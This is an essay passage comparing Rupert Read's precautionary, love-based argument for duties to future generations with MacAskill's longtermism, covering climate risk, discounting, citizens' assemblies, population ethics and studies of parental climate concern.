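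The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more general objection to the Precautionary Principle. He argues that every option carries risks, so a strict version of the principle would rule out all of them, including doing nothing. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, adding to the danger that Read fears most. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning coal. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others, partly because they wrongly believe that nature is benign.

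Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. They don't believe that nature is benign, only that it has survived billions of years of small changes, whereas new technologies have no such record. Their principle allows us to take risks that threaten only our own survival, as most do. This answers the complaint that caution would keep everyone at home. But the principle doesn't help when acting and not acting both risk ruin, and Sunstein himself has defended special precautions against catastrophe.

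The clause about alternatives in Read's own version gives him a better answer. He does not have to choose between reactors and coal, because he thinks a society could use renewable energy and consume far less energy overall. But he also thinks the necessary political change is unlikely. If voters refuse to cut their consumption, the safe alternative is not available, and society must again choose between nuclear power and fossil fuels. Read accepts that someone could think hard about the distant future and still favour nuclear power, as a "minuscule handful" of ecological thinkers do.

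### Is collapse certain or uncertain?

Read and Taleb's group argue that uncertainty in climate science strengthens the case for drastic action, whereas climate sceptics often say the science is too uncertain to justify it. Suppose that scientists expect 3 degrees of warming, that 5 degrees would mean ruin, and that forecast errors follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those errors is 1 degree, the chance of ruin is about 2%. If it is 2 degrees, the chance rises to 16%, even though the best estimate is still 3 degrees. Anyone who distrusts the climate models should therefore be more worried.

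The argument works only if the best estimate is on the safe side of the threshold. Suppose that ruin begins at 2 degrees and scientists still expect 3. The chance of ruin is then 84% with the smaller standard deviation and 69% with the larger, so more uncertainty lowers the risk. Read says that climate change will "almost certainly" bring down civilisation even if governments keep their promises under the 2015 Paris Agreement. This is a problem for him because, if he is right, doubts about the models are a reason for hope.

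Read could reply that collapse might be nearly certain while extinction remains uncertain, in which case his argument still applies to extinction. He also predicts collapse only if societies stay on roughly their present course, and he rejects in an endnote the view that it is bound to happen. Elsewhere he seems to be trying to motivate people. He says we should think of our civilisation as already finished, because people who treat collapse as one possibility among others will assume they can avoid it without changing much. He didn't need to make so strong a claim, since he said in his Accidental Gods interview that his argument requires only that we "may have" a serious environmental crisis.

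His stronger claim also makes it harder to reject desperate measures. Read calls proposals to cool the Earth with mirrors in the upper atmosphere insanely reckless. Taleb and colleagues would probably agree, since they warn that adding an intervention tends to create new dangers and prefer to remove the cause of the harm. But if collapse is almost certain without the mirrors, a dangerous experiment might be the safer choice. Read's objection is much more convincing if cutting emissions can still prevent collapse.

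The forecast dates from late 2020. Read expected about 3 to 4 degrees of warming if countries met their Paris pledges, and repeated the figure in his February 2021 excerpt for Resilience. The lower end was close to the United Nations Environment Programme's December 2020 projection of a little over 3 degrees. By November 2025 the programme's projection had fallen to between 2.3 and 2.5 degrees if countries carried out their pledges in full, and 2.8 degrees under the policies then in force. The 2.8-degree projection is still close to Read's range, and governments often break their pledges. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, does not forecast the end of civilisation at 3 degrees, so "almost certainly" is Read's own judgement.

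Read also wrote that "the next year or so is the last chance" to avert collapse, because governments were spending freely to recover from the pandemic and would not do so again soon. Without immediate and sweeping change, he said, all hope of holding warming to 1.5 degrees would be gone within a decade. He was broadly right about 1.5 degrees, which the UN now expects the world to pass, very probably by the mid-2030s. His claim about the last chance to avert collapse looks wrong, since projected warming continued to fall after his deadline. It also conflicts with his remark, a few pages earlier, that every bit of difference could decide whether someone's child lives or dies. If that is true, action after the deadline could still lead to a better outcome.

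### Citizens' assemblies and Guardians

Read does not trust elected politicians to act with enough caution, because they fear losing votes. He would give responsibility for the emergency to citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity and occupation. They would hear from experts, deliberate at length and decide how to bring emissions to zero. Read will not predict their decisions, but he suggests they might consider carbon rationing or an emergency wealth tax. Politicians could then tell angry voters that informed citizens had made the choice. He also wants local assemblies, which could keep communities running if national government failed.

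Ireland had already used assemblies to prepare the way for same-sex marriage and legal abortion. Read was also encouraged by France, where an assembly of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on the climate and President Emmanuel Macron promised to take up 146 of them. But the government weakened or dropped many of the proposals, and in 2021 the assembly's members gave it poor marks for its response. Read had already complained that the French assembly had too little power, and he wants his assemblies to have constitutional authority.

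After the emergency, the Guardians for Future Generations would take over as a permanent "super-jury", also chosen by lot. They would sit above Parliament, with power to veto new laws that harm future people, force a review of old ones and perhaps propose their own. Read expects them to embrace the Precautionary Principle, but choosing them by lot doesn't guarantee that they would. A veto is also better suited to stopping new dangers than to ending old ones. Guardians could use it to block an airport, but not to stop existing power stations from burning gas. They could also just as easily block the pylons that a wind farm needs.

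No country has given such a body a veto. Wales comes closest to the spirit of the proposal with its Future Generations Commissioner, a post created by law in 2015 and held by Derek Walker since 2023. The commissioner can investigate public bodies and make recommendations, but cannot overrule them. The commissioner's advice can still have some effect. Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and the environmental damage it would do. The European Union took a smaller step in December 2024, when Glenn Micallef became the first European commissioner responsible for fairness between generations.

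## How does Read's argument differ from longtermism?

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) rests on three claims: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives better. Read accepts all three but is a fierce critic of longtermism. He replied to MacAskill in *Earth vs. Futurism* (2022), an article republished on the website Resilience. He and Émile Torres, a former longtermist, wrote a longer reply, *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, which is on Read's own website. They complain that longtermism is a short-sighted ideology that has taken a good name, and they call their own outlook "long-term thinking".

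### How longtermists argue

A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans have existed for about 300,000. MacAskill estimates that if we last as long as other mammals and our population holds steady, some 80 trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for each person alive today. A small effect on all of them could outweigh a large effect on us.

Most actions leave no trace after a few centuries, so longtermists need a way to identify those that do. Hyde (2023) says MacAskill combines expected value theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, with a framework of "significance, persistence, contingency". Significance is how much better or worse something makes the world while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is the extent to which it would not have happened anyway. Human extinction would be enormously significant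 and permanent, and it may well depend on what people do this century.

Greaves and MacAskill go further in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, first circulated in 2019 and now a chapter of the Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, every near-best option is also near-best for the far future. They suppose, for example, that a billion dollars of well-chosen research on AI safety would cut the chance of a final catastrophe by one in 100,000, so each $100 would cut it by one in a trillion. Their main estimate is that the future would hold 10²⁴ lives without such a catastrophe, which makes that $100 worth a trillion lives in expectation. If the future would hold only 10¹⁴ lives, the $100 would still be worth a hundred, while the same sum spent on mosquito nets saves about a fortieth of a life.

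### Discounting and irreversible loss

Governments usually discount the later effects of a new road or reactor when deciding whether to build it. At 3% a year, a harm worth £1 million counts as about £52,000 if it happens a century from now, and as 38 pence if it happens in five hundred years. Read finds it incredible that mainstream economists accept this, since parents will readily sacrifice their present for their children's future. He also thinks our ignorance of the future is no reason to care less about it. He says people who face dangers that nobody can foresee need more protection, and that we should leave them the healthiest ecosystems we can.

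Longtermists agree with Read that a harm matters no less because it happens later. Read describes discounting as treating each year as slightly less important than the one before. He overlooks that economists also discount because they expect later generations to be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good. A mother who would die for her daughter can still think that £100 will help her daughter more as a poor student than as a rich pensioner.

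The economists' reasoning would support Read if he is right about collapse. If our descendants will be poorer than we are, then by the same formula a pound is worth more to them than to us. Uncertainty about the discount rate helps him too, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998. Suppose you can't decide whether the right rate is 1% or 5%. Over 200 years, a harm keeps 14% of its weight at 1% and almost none at 5%. The average is about 7%, equivalent to a single rate of 1.35%, so the lower rate dominates.

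Read and the longtermists also agree that an irreversible catastrophe is worse in kind than a recoverable one, although Read doesn't present this as agreement. In the Resilience article, he accuses longtermists of finding the death of 99% of humanity "acceptable" as long as the survivors re-industrialise. The example goes back to Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. That doesn't make the first war acceptable, any more than murder is acceptable because massacre is worse. Read's own idea of ruin makes a similar distinction between irreversible and recoverable harm. Much of his disagreement with MacAskill is therefore about the facts, since MacAskill thinks climate change is much less likely than artificial intelligence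 or an engineered pandemic to end civilisation for good.

### Love or impartial concern

For a longtermist, someone born in the year 5000 matters because her life can go well or badly, just as your daughter's can. This concern is impartial and direct, so it doesn't depend on her being your descendant or on care passing undiminished through a hundred generations of parents.

Impartial concern makes it harder to justify favoring one's own child, a problem Read's approach avoids. If $100 can do as much good as Greaves and MacAskill calculate, a mother has to justify spending it on her son's birthday. Read bases her duty to future generations on her love for her son, so she doesn't have to justify that love. In practice the difference is smaller than it seems, because Read also asks her to give up most of her money.

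The two views also disagree about what we owe. Read mainly wants us to stop destroying what later people will need, whereas MacAskill wants the future to go as well as possible and thinks that extra people with good lives would make it better. In the Resilience article, Read calls it a "real clanger" to think that deciding not to create huge numbers of extra people is as bad as wrecking the conditions our descendants will live in. Most people would agree, since deciding against a third child wrongs nobody, unlike poisoning your children's water.

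Yet in *Parents for a Future* Read says that future people are easy to harm and, in the extreme, easy "to prevent from existing at all". He can hold both views if extinction is bad for some reason other than the number of missing people. He suggests one such reason when he praises the film *Children of Men*, in which women can no longer have babies and life loses much of its meaning for everyone left. On this view, extinction would take away something living people care about, the prospect that others will come after them.

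### Counting people and counting generations

If every couple has one child, someone who counts people will say that each generation matters half as much as the last, not equally, as Read claims. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive now and that each of them gives one unit of care to each of their descendants:

| Generation | People | Ancestors alive today, per person | Total care from people alive today |
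|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 4 billion | 2 | 8 billion units |
| Grandchildren | 2 billion | 4 | 8 billion units |
| Great-grandchildren | 1 billion | 8 | 8 billion units |

The total stays the same because, with each generation, a person has twice as many ancestors alive today to care about them. A government might have to choose between protecting the children and protecting both later generations from the same injury. It would protect the children if it counted people, by 4 billion to 3 billion, but the later generations if it added up the care, by 16 billion units to 8 billion.

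This supports Read's claim only if the population halves. If every couple has two children, each generation has 8 billion people, and total care rises from 16 billion units for children to 32 billion for grandchildren and 64 billion for great-grandchildren. Equal love for every descendant would then make later generations matter more than earlier ones, until family lines began to overlap. Read would have to say that a generation matters as a whole, however many people it contains, but love for individual descendants doesn't show that.

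Read and Torres offer a starker example. In World A, 20 billion people live at once, "party hard" and wreck everything, and humanity ends within a lifetime. In World B, only a million people live in each generation, but humanity lasts another 300,000 years, for a total of 10 billion people. Read and Torres prefer World B and say longtermists would have to prefer World A because it contains twice as many happy people.

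Someone who cares only about total happiness would choose World A if the lives were equally good. But the example works only because it limits World B to 10 billion people. In any realistic case, longtermists would be horrified by the party because it would prevent trillions of later lives. The example does show that Read values the survival of humanity in itself. The philosopher Johann Frick defended a similar view in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). The view is attractive, but how long humanity survives can't be all that matters. Few people would choose a million people per generation for 300,000 years over a billion per generation, living equally well, for 290,000 years.

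Read and Torres are less fair to MacAskill in another example. They imagine 100 people, each with a happiness level of 100. Doubling everyone's happiness would bring the total to 20,000, while adding 20,000 people at level 1 would bring it to 30,000. They say MacAskill must choose to add the people. But MacAskill is unsure which theory of population is right, and he recommends a compromise in which adding a person improves the world only if that person's happiness is above some low but positive level. If that level is 2, each of the 20,000 new people makes the world slightly worse, so he should choose to double everyone's happiness instead.

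Read himself counts people when it helps his argument. He argues in his book that if future people could vote they would "out-vote us every time", and he uses this to justify giving the Guardians a veto. This is close to MacAskill's reasoning about 80 trillion future people. The argument also fails in Read's own example of a shrinking population, because 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion and so on never add up to more than the 8 billion people alive today.

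Giving people who don't yet exist a permanent majority would also be alarming. Read and Torres quote the political scientist Joseph Nye, who warned that crude utilitarian sums would create a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". They accept the warning but think that the present generation is now the dictator. Read adds in his book that democracy should look for decisions that are best for everyone, which is a better argument for representing future people than the number of votes they would have.

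### People who would not otherwise exist

Who is born depends on which people have children together and when they conceive. A policy as sweeping as carbon rationing would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After two or three centuries, the population would consist entirely of people who would not have existed without rationing. This leads to what Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose we go on burning fossil fuels, and the people of 2300 have hard lives that are still worth living. They can't complain that we made them worse off, because if we had stopped, they would never have existed.

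Read compares nuclear waste to an arrow, an example from the same book, but the comparison doesn't solve the problem. Parfit used the arrow to argue that distance in time is no better an excuse than distance in space. But his archer wounds someone who would have existed anyway, and the arrow leaves that person worse off.

Nuclear waste may be different, as Parfit showed. He imagined a community that chooses a cheap energy policy and buries its nuclear waste where no earthquake is likely for several centuries. Much later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people, whose lives had been worth living. These people would never have existed if the community had chosen the safer policy. Parfit still thought the choice was wrong. He concluded that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular, and many longtermists agree.

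Read and Torres suggest another answer when they say that we are responsible for future people "whoever exactly they turn out to be". The philosopher Caspar Hare defended this kind of concern in 2007. A woman who waits to recover from an illness before conceiving will have a different child than if she had not waited, but she has still acted out of concern for her child's health. Similarly, a man can want his grandchildren to have clean water without knowing who they will be.

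This works well for the weak reading of the iteration argument, since your daughter already exists and can complain no matter which children she has. It works less well for the strong reading, because we usually love particular people. Once your daughter has a son, she won't wish she had had a healthier child instead, and she may be glad of the history that produced him. Concern for whoever happens to be born is closer to the longtermist's impartial goodwill than to the love Read started from.

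### Mars, uploading and artificial intelligence

Read thinks people are very unlikely ever to settle Mars, and that the energy and materials used in trying would speed up ecological breakdown on Earth. He finds uploading a mind to a computer barely intelligible, because he doubts that human wisdom could exist without a body. He also attacks plans to remove carbon from the air, which the more hopeful scenarios for the Paris Agreement rely on, saying that the technology does not exist. It did exist on a tiny scale, at a plant the Swiss company Climeworks had opened near Zurich in 2017, designed to capture about 900 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

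Read portrays longtermists as wanting to conquer the galaxy and fill it with simulated minds, and some do hope for something like this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) how many potential lives are lost for each year we delay settling space. But he concluded that safety mattered far more than speed, since cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), wants humanity to make itself safe and then reflect for as long as it needs before doing anything irreversible.

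MacAskill is keener on growth than Read. He fears that if technology stopped advancing, humanity would be stuck with dangerous weapons and no good defence against them. He also wants to leave coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a collapse could use it to industrialise again. Read and Torres want the coal left there too, but this reason horrifies them because the survivors would repeat the mistake that ruined their ancestors.

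Read's view of artificial intelligence has shifted. In 2022 he called superintelligence a "speculative" threat that distracted people from the climate. The pace of AI progress has since made that description hard to defend. In his review with Torres, he agrees that it is dangerous to try to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities. They propose a moratorium, citing the treaties that banned biological and chemical weapons, and say that MacAskill won't even discuss one. But the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group with many longtermist links, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems.

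### No matter how slim the chance

One objection to the calculation about AI safety research is that if a one-in-a-trillion change in risk can outweigh saving a child's life today, then anyone who can describe a big enough catastrophe can demand our money. Greaves and MacAskill take this seriously, but they reply that for society as a whole, the chances of preventing disaster are not that small. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Emma Curran raises the related objection that such spending improves each future person's prospects only minutely, so each has only a weak claim on us, and that weak claims do not add up to a strong one, however many there are. Her objection is much weaker against the case for climate action, because heating will almost certainly harm a great many people.

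Read's argument is more vulnerable than longtermism to objections about tiny risks, at least where he states it most boldly. He writes that if an action could result in catastrophe, it isn't worth the risk "no matter how slim the chance". A longtermist multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the number of lives at stake, so a small enough probability eventually stops mattering. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, a one in 10³⁰ risk of losing them all is an expected loss of a millionth of a life, which she can ignore. Read doesn't multiply, so on his wording the same risk would rule out the action.

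He could appeal to the limits that his paper with Taleb sets on the Precautionary Principle, or to his own proviso that a safer alternative must exist. He also relies on probability when he dismisses Mars as a refuge because we are so unlikely to get there. It is sensible not to count on an unlikely rescue, but some people want a settlement on Mars as a backup in case the Earth is ruined despite our best efforts. If no chance of ruin is too slim to matter, he can't reject that backup just because we will probably never need it. He has to argue that it would cost too much or do too much damage, which means weighing one risk against another.

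### Does love for children move people?

Read claims his argument is "far more emotionally resonant" than appeals to abstract future generations. He said on the Accidental Gods podcast that people are "not too bad" at caring about suffering in distant places but struggle to think about distant times. If he is right, reminding people of a child they love should change what they do.

Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, people wrote a letter about what they were doing to keep the planet habitable, addressed to a child they were close to, who would read it as an adult 25 years later. This exercise raised support for climate policies more than any other, but only by 2.6%. None of the exercises got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and some led them to do less. The trial had no matching letter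 to an unknown descendant, so we can't tell from it whether love for a particular child made the difference.

Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber (2015) came closer to Read's birthday exercise. They asked some of their 312 American participants to write about how they wanted future generations to remember them. Out of a possible $10 bonus, this group then offered about 45% more to an environmental charity than the others did. The result is encouraging for Read, although the exercise may work by appealing to vanity, and he tells his readers to try not to be egotistical about it.

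Having a child seems to change much less. Using a large British household survey, Gregory Thomas and colleagues (2018) found that people did a few environmentally friendly things slightly less often after becoming parents. Only those who had already been very concerned about the environment became keener to live sustainably, and only slightly. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2020) found no increase in environmental concern among New Zealanders who became parents. Read could answer that this is his complaint, since he thinks parents have not yet seen what their love commits them to.

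An experiment in North Carolina is more encouraging for Read. Danielle Lawson and colleagues (2019) found that when children aged 10 to 14 studied climate change at school, their parents' concern about it grew more than that of parents in a comparison group. The effect was strongest among conservative parents, who had been the least concerned beforehand, and daughters were more persuasive than sons. Conservative parents are the kind Read hoped to reach, but those in the study were listening to a child they already knew and loved, not thinking about that child's distant descendants.
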